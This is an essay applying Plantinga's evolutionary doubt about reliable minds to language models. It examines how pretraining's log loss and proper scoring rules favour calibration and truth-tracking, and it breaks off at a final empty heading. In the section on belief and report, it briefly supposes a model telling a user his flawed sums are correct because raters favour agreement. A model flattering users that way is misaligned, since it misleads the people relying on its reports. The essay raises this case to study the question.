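# Prediction, Selection and Reliability: Does the Doubt about Evolved Minds Apply to Language Models?

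## What is the worry about evolved minds, and what would it take to apply it to a trained machine?

The evolutionary reliability worry is a philosophical argument that minds produced by natural selection have reason to doubt their own reliability. A belief-forming process, such as memory or eyesight, is reliable in a given domain if it tends to produce mostly true beliefs there. Natural selection preserves traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. A brain that steers its owner towards food and away from predators will therefore spread, whether or not its beliefs are true. Proponents conclude that our evolutionary history gives no assurance that our beliefs are mostly true.

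Charles Darwin raised the doubt in a letter of 1881, where he asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga made it a formal argument in 1993, and most of the later literature responds to him. His target was naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He does not object to evolution itself, since he thinks God could have guided it towards minds capable of knowledge. Readers can set aside the religious conclusion, because the step that might apply to machines comes earlier, where he uses the way a mind was produced as a reason to doubt its beliefs.

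Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also get their abilities from a process that keeps whatever scores well, so the same doubt might apply to them.

### Plantinga's argument

The argument in Plantinga's *Evolution versus Naturalism* starts from the premise, which his critics mostly grant, that selection acts on behaviour. A belief affects survival only through what the organism does because of it. But behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. Someone who believes there is water to the south will walk south if he is thirsty and stay put if he isn't. Many pairs of belief and desire can therefore produce the same useful action, and in many of those pairs the belief is false.

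Suppose a prehistoric hominid named Paul meets a hungry tiger. He thinks it is a big friendly cat and wants to stroke it, but he believes the best way to stroke it is to run away, so he runs. His beliefs are absurd, but he does what a well-informed man would do. A process that selects only on behaviour cannot favour a neighbour who runs because he knows the tiger is dangerous over Paul.

One lucky escape does not show that a creature could survive with mostly false beliefs. To argue that it could, Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, imagined a tribe whose members take every object for a witch. They believe one witch is good to eat and another is likely to bite. If there are no witches, nearly all their beliefs are false, yet they eat and avoid the right things. He concludes that a record of adaptive behaviour is at best a "third-rate reason" for thinking one's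 beliefs are mostly true.

He then puts the matter as a probability. Let R be the claim that our faculties are reliable, N naturalism, E current evolutionary theory, and C the claim that the content of a belief (what the belief is about) affects behaviour. Then:

$$P(R \mid N\&E) = P(R \mid N\&E\&C)\,P(C \mid N\&E) + P(R \mid N\&E\&\neg C)\,P(\neg C \mid N\&E)$$

Plantinga thinks a naturalist should consider C more likely false than true, strange as that sounds. If a belief is a structure in the nervous system, its physical properties move the muscles, and they would seemingly do so in the same way whatever the belief was about. Selection then could not act on whether beliefs are true. He supposes, purely for illustration, that C has a 0.7 probability of being false, and that the probability of reliable faculties is 0.2 in that case and 0.9 if content does affect behaviour. The overall probability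 of reliable faculties is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. His considered claim is that this probability is either low or inscrutable, meaning that nobody can put a value on it.

Once Plantinga grants the 0.9 for the sake of argument, the examples of Paul and the witches lower the probability very little. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from his supposition that the content of beliefs has no effect on behavior. Without that supposition, he has to fall back on saying that the probability is inscrutable.

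The last step relies on the idea of a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief a person already holds. Suppose an explorer on a distant planet finds something like a radio, which emits English sentences about things she knows nothing about, such as the current weather in Beijing. At first she believes them. Then she realizes that she has no idea who built the device or what it is for, so she can't estimate how likely it is to be right. This gives her a defeater for her trust in it. Plantinga holds that the naturalist is in the same position with his own faculties. Testing them wouldn't help, because he would have to use the same faculties to run the test and read the result.

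### The standard reply

Most critics answer that a single false belief may help an animal, but a faculty that keeps producing false beliefs will not. Law (2009), in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, describes a hominid who always expects the opposite of what he has observed. He sees others eat and live, and concludes that eating kills. If he also wants to die, he eats and comes to no harm. Then he sees that those who hunt get food, and concludes that hunting brings none. He still wants food, because he thinks eating will kill him, but he sees no point in hunting for it, so he stays at home and starves. A desire that makes one of his false beliefs harmless makes the next one harmful, whereas true beliefs help an animal pursue whatever goals it has. Systematic error is therefore harmful, and selection should mostly remove it. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection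 Does Care about Truth*, defend this reply but don't claim that evolved minds are perfect. They expect reliability to vary by domain, with quick rules of thumb that give up some accuracy for speed, and with a bias towards whichever mistake does less harm.

The dispute is unresolved. The witch tribe escapes Law's objection because its error is the same everywhere and never changes a choice. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, had already replied to such examples that selection acts only on variants that have actually occurred in a population, not on every variant a philosopher can conceive. Zebras lack machine guns because no ancestral zebra had one, and likewise nobody has shown that witch-believers ever existed to compete. The probabilities are also disputed. Plantinga reasons that if truth makes no difference to whether a belief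 is adaptive, each belief has about an even chance of being true, and the chance that at least three quarters of 1,000 independent beliefs are true is below 10⁻⁵⁸. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, objects that a belief formed in response to one's surroundings is nothing like a coin toss, and that treating it as one assumes that the faculty is unreliable.

Common sense seems to favour the critics on beliefs about food, predators and terrain, though simulations of perception under selection have since complicated even that. Plantinga says that any assurance from adaptive behaviour would not extend to philosophy and theoretical science, and Fitelson and Sober also think it would be unsurprising, on evolutionary grounds, if people were less gifted in those fields.

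### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It computes the probabilities with a neural network, a long calculation that contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in stages.

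In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather an enormous body of text, give the model the start of a passage, and compare the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens with the token that actually came next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this many times produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. According to *Truthful AI* (2021), this kind of training teaches a system to imitate what people would say or write in a given context.

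*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the models people normally talk to have had further training after pretraining, so an argument about pretraining alone may fail for them. This further training is called post-training. In part of it, the model still learns to predict text, but the text is example conversations. Another part is reinforcement learning, or reward-based training, in which the model produces an output, something scores it, and the procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Its predictions then serve as the scores. In other set-ups a program computes the score, for instance by checking the answer to a sum.

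Training on human ratings resembles natural selection in that raters see only a network's answers, not the internal process that produced them. Two networks that give the same answers by different internal routes therefore earn the same score.

### What "belief" and "world model" mean for a machine

Plantinga could assume that his creatures have beliefs, but whether language models do is disputed. One objection, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses, is that a system trained only to predict the next word does not value truth, and so has no beliefs. *Are language models rational?* grants that a model's internal states may represent the world, but treats whether they amount to beliefs as a further question.

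We can take up the reliability question without settling this. Here, a model's "belief" is an internal state that represents something as being the case and that the model uses to compute its outputs. A world model is a larger internal structure of the same kind, which represents how some part of the world is arranged or how it changes, and which the system uses. A network has a world model if it gives street directions using an internal map of the streets, but not if it has only stored a list of routes. Neither term implies consciousness or a mind.

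A model's belief in this sense can differ from its report, which is what it asserts. If raters like agreement, a model might tell a user that his sums are correct while its internal states accurately represent an error in the third line. Evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other, and much confusion about whether language models "know" things comes from treating belief and report as the same.

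These definitions require a state's content to be used, so they exclude states whose content does nothing. That removes the part of Plantinga's argument that produced the low probability. The machine version has to rest on compensation, in which one state cancels the effect of another's error, as in Paul's case. This is harder to arrange inside a network than it first appears. Boudry and Vlerick give the example of a pocket calculator on which someone swaps the printed labels of the 3 and 4 keys. The same keys still give the same results, because the wiring determines which key is the 3 key. Similarly, if a network had an internal state that seemed to place Canberra in New Zealand, and a later step always turned this into Australia before any output, the sensible reading would be that the state meant Australia all along. Still, an error can survive wherever no scored output depends on it,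 and there may be many such places.

### The schema

Without the biology, what is left of the worry is a principle about any process that keeps what scores well:

> A process that rewards X gives reason to expect Y only if Y makes a difference to X.

For natural selection, X is survival and reproduction, and Y is reliable belief. Plantinga and his critics can both accept the principle, but they disagree about whether true belief makes enough of a difference to survival. The closest thing to the principle in the literature is Fitelson and Sober's remark that two logically independent properties will in general be correlated only if one causes the other or both have a common cause.

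The mention of a common cause matters because Y can also arise as a by-product. Their example is resistance to malaria, which in some populations goes with anaemia because one gene produces both. Selection for resistance therefore also produces anaemia, which does nothing for survival. So "makes a difference" has to cover both Y and anything that shares a cause with Y. The principle also states only a necessary condition. Accurate beliefs might help a great deal and still fail to appear if no available variant has them. And the difference has to show up in cases that actually arise during the process, which is more likely for true beliefs about tigers than for true beliefs about Gödel's theorems.

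The machine case is easier in one respect. Plantinga's naturalist can check his faculties only by using those same faculties. A language model is more like the radio on the distant planet, whose reports about the weather in Beijing doubters can check independently. Whatever the schema implies about a model's origins, it gives doubters a starting expectation that tests can overturn, at least on subjects where somebody can check the answers.

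### The proposed disanalogy

The case for treating pretraining differently has three premises.

1. Natural selection rewards outcomes. An organism leaves descendants or it doesn't, and its beliefs count only through what it does.
2. Reward-based training rewards outcomes. An output earns a high score or it doesn't, and the model's internal states count only through the output.
3. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction. The score depends on how much probability the model gave to what actually came next.

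The conclusion is that the evolutionary reliability worry may carry over to reward-based training but spares pretraining.

The argument is attractive because of its third premise. Paul's survival depends on his desires as well as his beliefs, so a convenient desire can make up for false beliefs. A base model's output is itself a prediction, and the score measures its accuracy, so it seems that no desire could make up for a bad prediction.

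But a language model is trained to predict text, and people write down plenty of falsehoods. Under the schema, accurate prediction of text leads to accurate beliefs about the world only if having such beliefs makes a difference to how well the model predicts. *Truthful AI* claims that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives some false answers precisely because it is good at its training objective. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* is more hopeful, suggesting that the best possible prediction of the next word may well require generally true beliefs about the world. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning rewards true answers. This puts some of the pressure towards truth in the stage that the second premise groups with natural selection, since the rewarded outcome can be a true answer if the scorer checks for truth.

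All three premises are open to challenge, and even if they hold, the conclusion covers only base models. Most people consult systems that have been through both kinds of training, and the second kind changes the weights that the first kind set.

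## What does training a model to predict the next word reward?

The argument that the doubt about evolved minds does not apply to pretraining assumes that pretraining rewards accurate prediction. Developers score predictions with one formula, which determines what counts as accurate, how large a penalty each mistake gets, and which mistakes get none.

### The score for a single token

Suppose a training passage reaches the words "Tomorrow's forecast:" and the next token is "rain". The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "rain", measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is zero only for a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The formula doesn't include the probabilities of the other tokens, but they still matter because all the probabilities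 must add up to one, so any probability the model gives to "dry" leaves less for "rain".

Training lowers the average of this loss over a very large body of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write out the objective, which in simpler notation is

$$L(w) = \underset{\text{passages}}{\text{average}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(-\ln q_w(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)\big)$$

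Here w stands for the model's weights, N for the number of predictions in a passage, $t_1,\dots,t_i$ for the tokens so far, and $q_w$ for the probability the model gives to the next token. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by calculating, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moving the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Now suppose that "rain" follows this phrase 70% of the time and "dry" the other 30%. The network's last step converts a raw score for each token into a probability, and q is the probability it gives to "rain". Each time "rain" comes, gradient descent pushes the raw score for "rain" up in proportion to 1 − q. Each time "dry" comes, it pushes that score down in proportion to q. The average push is 0.7 × (1 − q) − 0.3 × q, which simplifies to 0.7 − q. It is upward when q is below 0.7, downward when q is above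 0.7, and zero when q is 0.7.

The model cannot get this figure by counting how often each continuation follows each exact passage. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so reliable counts would take an impossible amount of text. The model can still reach 0.7 because it uses the same weights for many similar passages, and the adjustments training makes to those weights add up across all of them.

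### Why the loss is lowest when the model matches the text

Take one context, and let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next in the kind of text the model trains on. Let q(y) be the model's probability for the same token. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It does not contain q, so the model cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) averages both parts over all contexts and calls the averages the irreducible and the reducible loss.

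The divergence is never negative, and a short argument shows why. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only when z is 1. Put q(y)/p(y) in place of z, multiply by p(y) and add up over the tokens:

$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y \big(q(y)-p(y)\big) \;=\; 0$$

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

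In the rain example, a model that gives 0.7 to "rain" and 0.3 to "dry" has an average loss of 0.611 nats, all of which is entropy. A model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.765 nats. Its loss is lower than the first model's on the 70% of occasions when "rain" comes, but its higher loss when "dry" comes outweighs this on average. The difference of 0.154 nats is the divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even the best possible predictor has an average loss equal to the entropy, which is 0.611 nats here.

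### Scores that separate forecasts and scores that do not

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed the theory of such scores in the 1970s to assess probability forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the definitions. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she holds, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The log loss is strictly proper.

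Many natural-looking scores lack this property. One gives a point if the outcome the forecaster ranked most likely happens, and nothing otherwise. Another, the linear score, gives her the probability she put on what happened, so a forecast of 0.9 for rain earns 0.9 if it rains. The table compares both with log loss on the rain example. Lower is better for log loss, and higher is better for the other two.

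| Probability on "rain" / "dry" | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected top-guess score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.685 | 0.70 | 0.504 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.70 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.70 | 0.696 |

All four forecasts get the same top-guess score. Gneiting and Raftery classify this score as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score but many dishonest ones do equally well. The linear score is worse because it rewards exaggeration, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

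Only the log loss singles out 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery cite a theorem by the statistician José Bernardo that gives a reason to choose the logarithm, at least for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. Under certain regularity conditions, any proper score that depends only on the probability given to what happened must be a logarithm, up to a scale factor and a term that the forecast doesn't affect.

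Pretraining relies on a less familiar use of proper scoring rules than weather forecasting does. A proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to state the probabilities she already holds, but a new language model has only random weights and no probabilities worth stating. Pretraining instead fits the model by optimising a strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a model fitted this way will approach the true distribution as the data grow, provided that it can represent that distribution. Developers can also use proper scoring rules as rewards in post-training, which is a separate use.

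### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other probabilities. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 come next about 70% of the time, and so on. A model whose probabilities matched the true ones would be calibrated, but no real model matches them exactly, so any calibration in real models needs another explanation.

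Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its loss. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the top token in a large group of contexts, but that token follows only 70% of the time. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 wherever the model outputs it would lower the loss without any new knowledge of the world. If training has removed all such gains, the model is calibrated, even if its forecasts are far from the best possible.

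Minimising a proper loss does not always produce a well-calibrated model. Their example is logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the data. When the true probability jumps from 0 to one half and then to 1, the curve cannot follow the jumps, and even the best-fitting curve is badly miscalibrated. An earlier generation of image classifiers was also poorly calibrated, which they attribute to the networks fitting small training sets so closely that the loss on new images no longer followed the training loss.

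Large base models do well on this measure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 23 of them, from 14 million to 72 billion weights, on web text from August 2026, later than the release of any of the models. They sorted the predictions into 15 groups by the probability of the top token and compared each group's average probability with how often that token came next. The average gap was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. Fitting corrections that used only the models' own probabilities gave tiny gains. They caution that these small gains don't rule out larger errors that the corrections they tried could not fix.

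Calibration alone is a modest achievement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a model is calibrated even if it ignores its context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. The loss also rewards using the context. Suppose half of the passages that contain the forecast phrase mention dark clouds earlier, and "rain" follows in 95% of those and 45% of the others. A model that always gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 is calibrated and has an average loss of 0.611 nats. A model that gives 0.95 when clouds are mentioned and 0.45 otherwise is also calibrated, but its average loss is 0.443 nats. For calibrated models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the reducible loss is exactly the information about the next token that the context contains and the model fails to use. This part of the objective could favour knowledge, because facts about the world often help to connect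 a context with what comes next.

Calibration over tokens also differs from calibration over statements. A model can say that the capital of France is "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either wording alone doesn't show how confident the model is in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated across four sets of questions. When the same models reasoned step by step before answering, their calibration broke down. The paper's explanation is that a model can easily correct its calibration only if it can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to reach a given answer.

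### Why a convenient desire cannot rescue a bad forecast

Plantinga's hominid Paul survived with false beliefs because only his running mattered. Survival is like the top-guess score in this respect. A hominid who thinks a tiger is 51% likely to attack and one who thinks it is 99% likely will both run and live. Any belief that leads to the right choice is good enough, and odd desires allow more beliefs to lead to it.

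A base model has much less room for this, because its output is the probability itself. Unlike Paul, it takes no further action that a desire could change, and any departure from the true probabilities raises the expected loss. Suppose part of a network made cheerful words more probable, and shifted the probability of "dry" from its true value of 0.3 to 0.5. The expected loss would rise from 0.611 to 0.693, and gradient descent would then weaken the tendency.

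A human forecaster whose brother runs an open-air festival might accept a worse score to predict a dry weekend. The guarantee that honesty is her best strategy assumes that she cares only about the score. In pretraining, the loss is the score, and practically nothing else changes the weights, so no outside reward can make up for a bad forecast. The model's forecasts also can't bring about what they predict, because the next token is already in the text.

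All of this helps keep forecasts about text accurate. Whether forecasting text well requires a grasp of what is true is a separate question.

### Rare facts barely move the average

The loss is an average over tokens, so a fact counts in proportion to how often it affects the next word, multiplied by how much it changes the prediction when it does. As an invented example, suppose the rain phrase occurs once in every million tokens and a certain person's birthday once in every ten billion. Giving "rain" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7 adds 0.154 nats per occurrence, which raises the average loss by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Spreading probability evenly over 365 dates, instead of predicting the right birthday, adds 5.9 nats per occurrence but raises the average by only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The rain error therefore adds about 260 times as much to the average loss, even though the birthday error is almost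 forty times larger per occurrence. With limited weights and training, the rain error gets corrected first.

The formula takes no account of how much a fact matters. Giving the correct drug dose a low probability adds no more to the loss than giving an adjective the same low probability, though a wrong dose could kill a patient. Much of the loss also concerns wording. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, argue that penalising a model for putting "mom" where the text has "mother" biases it towards surface form. This criticism is partly unfair, because a model that gives both words their correct probabilities reaches the lowest possible loss. But learning how often people use each synonym takes up capacity and teaches the model little about mothers.

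Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no general pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it didn't see in training. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a calibrated model must produce false statements about such facts at a rate close to the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. The number of facts seen once gives an estimate of how many more the model has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, base models should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so the effect doesn't depend on people writing falsehoods. But Kalai and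 Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear many times, or about answers that follow from rules, as in arithmetic.

A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has no false belief about the birthday, and its forecast accurately reflects its lack of information. The falsehood appears when the program picks one of those dates and writes it down as the answer. The loss scores the forecast but does not score that assertion.

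### Right forecasts from faulty internal states

Because the loss depends only on the output probabilities, training can't correct errors inside the network that cancel before they reach the output. Suppose one part of a network always overestimates the chance of rain as 0.9, and a later part always lowers it to 0.7. The loss is 0.611, the lowest possible given that phrase alone, and the average gradient at the output is zero, so gradient descent doesn't correct either part.

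So Paul's trick can still happen inside the network, but it is harder. Two errors in a hominid need only lead to the right choice, whereas two errors in a network have to cancel numerically, or the difference affects the loss. An internal state also usually feeds many forecasts. If a network represented a winter scene as summer, it would need one correction to predict "snow", another to predict "coat", and a third to predict the early sunset. A single accurate state would support all three predictions without these corrections. This argument is close to Law's reply to Plantinga, and it is weakest for states that feed only one or two forecasts, because there a single correction is enough. It concerns what training favours, so only looking inside trained networks could show how often such arrangements occur.

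### Short of the minimum and outside the training text

The loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, but real training approaches that ideal slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to the loss of publicly available models of different sizes. In their fits, the reducible loss falls as a power of the number of weights, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31 depending on the family of models. At those rates, halving the reducible loss requires a model about nine to thirty-eight times larger. Cagnetta and colleagues similarly find that more training text lets a model use words further back in the context, but each addition of text brings a smaller gain.

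Nobody knows exactly how far a given model is from the minimum loss, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimated the minimum for other kinds of data, such as images and video, by fitting a constant that the loss would approach with unlimited data and computation, but for language it reported only the full loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate the minimum for text, and they call the uncertainty about it the most important limitation of their results.

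The result also applies only to text like the model's training data, and users ask many questions that almost nobody has written down before. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The usual riddle has a trick answer, and a model may get an unusual variant wrong if it was rare in the training data.

A less obvious shift happens whenever a model writes more than a few words. In pretraining, the context always comes from existing text, but when the model writes, the context includes its own earlier tokens. A small error at one step therefore makes the next context slightly different from those the model was trained on. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves a bound on the resulting mismatch that grows with the length of the text, so in the worst case even a small gap in loss does little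 to limit the mismatch over long passages.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured the effect in base models with 0.4 to 72 billion weights. They compared each model's average loss on its own generated text with its loss on human text. The two should be equal, but the loss on generated text kept rising as the passages got longer. They suggest this happens because a model has to give some probability to many rare tokens that it saw only once, and when it produces one, the text goes off course. Larger models did somewhat better on code but barely better on Wikipedia articles and stories, where the error shrank in proportion to model size raised to the power of about −0.05. They calculate that even at a power of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much training data.

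## Does predicting text well require tracking what is true?

Pretraining pushes a model to give each continuation of a text the probability with which writers use it. Giving a high probability to whichever continuation is true is a separate target. If nearly all writers get a fact right, such as a country's capital or a drug's dose, a model that matches the text also matches the fact, but if many of them get it wrong, the model can't match both.

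### A question that most writers get wrong

Suppose a question has one true answer and one popular false answer, and 40% of the texts that answer it give the true one. A model that matches the text gives the true answer a probability of 0.4, and its average loss is

$$-0.4\ln 0.4 - 0.6\ln 0.6 = 0.673 \text{ nats.}$$

A model that puts 0.95 on the truth and 0.05 on the popular mistake has an average loss of

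$$-0.4\ln 0.95 - 0.6\ln 0.05 = 1.818 \text{ nats.}$$

The second model loses only 0.05 nats when the writer is right, but 3 nats when the writer is wrong, which happens more often. Training would therefore lower its probability for the true answer from 0.95 to 0.4.

Assigning the true answer a probability of 0.4 doesn't mean that the model lacks that answer internally. A pollster can correctly report that 60% of people hold a mistaken view, and she may know the right answer herself. As with an unknown birthday, the forecast leads to a falsehood only when somebody uses it as an answer. On this question, a program that always writes the most probable answer will be wrong every time, while one that picks answers according to their probabilities will be wrong 60% of the time.

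### Why it pays to tell reliable sources apart

Real passages contain clues about who wrote them. Suppose half of the texts that answer the question are textbooks, which give the true answer 75% of the time, and the other half are rumours, which give it 5% of the time. The overall share of true answers is still 40%. A model that ignores the source has an average loss of at least 0.673 nats. A model that assigns the true answer a probability of 0.75 in textbooks and 0.05 in rumours has an average loss of 0.562 nats on textbooks and 0.199 on rumours, or 0.380 overall.

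A model could learn this one question at a time. Across thousands of questions, though, it would be more efficient to have one internal state for the reliability of the source and combine it with the true answer and the popular answer to each question. Such a state helps even when a passage has no label. If the passage contains a correct answer to one such question, the probability that it comes from a textbook rises from 0.5 to 0.94 by Bayes' rule, and the probability that its next answer will be true rises from 0.40 to 0.71. After a wrong answer, the probability that the next one will be true drops to 0.20. Using the earlier answer cuts the average loss on the next one to 0.539 nats. To use it, the model must register whether the earlier answer was true, or at least whether it was the answer that reliable sources give.

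Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much such a state is worth in a simplified setting. Each training example states two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose the model has memorised the correct answers and there are very many possible wrong ones. Working out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading then lowers its loss on the second fact by

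$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.693 nats when half the examples are true, and only 0.056 nats when 99% are. They then trained a very small transformer (the type of network that language models use) on examples that were 99% true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and at that stage it predicted the correct answers even in false examples. It developed an internal state that separated true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 steps, and at about the same time it became less confident of the correct answer after a false statement. When every example was true, no such state appeared, presumably because it would not have improved the predictions. In this experiment, the "true" answer is only the one that appears most often with a given subject.

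Tracking truth helps a model predict text to the extent that false statements cluster together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked both of two events from the same article as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect evidence, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and the article can be wrong. In a more direct test, they gave Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, statements to complete. The correct ending was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A good predictor of text should behave this way, but as a result a model will continue a false passage falsely even on subjects where it can supply the right answer.

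A general notion of reliability helps a model predict text only if sources that are right about one subject tend to be right about others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, using imaginary writers of arithmetic. Each arithmetic operation had a true and a false interpretation. In one training set, two writers mostly used the true interpretation of every operation and a third mostly used the false one. In another, each of these three writers was right about only two of the four operations. Both sets also included a writer who was right about three operations and never used the fourth. The model trained on the first set predicted that this writer would be right about the fourth operation too. The model trained on the second set predicted that this writer would be wrong about it, because the most similar writer in that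 set was wrong about it.

A cue to the source can also affect what a model learns from later text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of those aliases. One random string always came before correct definitions and another always came before wrong ones. Questions and answers elsewhere in the training text showed which definitions were correct. They then trained the model further on definitions of new aliases, with the same two strings but no questions. The model answered questions about a new alias better if its definition followed the string that had marked correct definitions than if it followed the other string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger in larger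 models. However, when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the definition had followed a string it had never seen before than if it had followed the string that had marked correct definitions, and they could not explain why.

### Can a system that only predicts words track truth?

The best-known sceptics deny that any of this could amount to tracking truth. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings together forms of words according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They argued that such a system can't be using a model of the world or of its reader, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) discussed what he calls the bare-bones model, which only assigns probabilities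 to the next token. He held that the mechanisms it uses to predict words cannot themselves be sensitive to whether the words are true. He accepted that it contains information, but compared it to an encyclopedia, which also contains information. In his view, saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this last step is a mistake. A model's output is a forecast about words, but the ability to distinguish truth from falsehood may be very useful for making that forecast. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns but needs beliefs about companies to make money. In decision theory generally, an agent aims only at what it values, and beliefs matter because they help it achieve that. They also compare the model to someone who forecasts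 coin tosses. She sees only heads and tails, but she may still estimate the coin's bias, which she can't observe, because the estimate improves her forecasts.

The sceptics' inference would also rule out abilities that animals clearly have. A hawk's eyesight is sensitive to where the mouse is, even though natural selection favours traits only for their effect on the number of offspring.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, complains that readers have more than once taken his earlier paper to be reductionist. He calls the bare-bones model "hardly an interesting case" compared with the conversational agents that people build from it, and says he generally prefers to ask how people use words. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to use the word "belief". The rest is about his claim that the mechanisms of prediction cannot be sensitive to truth. The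 transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained is evidence against that claim, because next-token training alone gave it a state that separated true examples from false ones, and it used that state in its predictions. The evidence is limited because "true" in that experiment meant "frequent".

Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that prediction must produce accurate beliefs. They cite the philosopher Stephen Stich for the point that some contexts put less pressure on us to have true beliefs. The philosopher Rory Smead describes strategic interactions in which creatures that misperceive the payoffs have an evolutionary advantage. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober and others have modelled when an organism should learn about its surroundings before acting and when it should not, so in some settings selection may not favour beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language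 models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, though in their own experiments, existing methods of reading a model's beliefs from its internal states generalised badly. They admit that they have not fully answered the objection that these states don't amount to a model of the world.

### When truth is cheaper to learn than opinion

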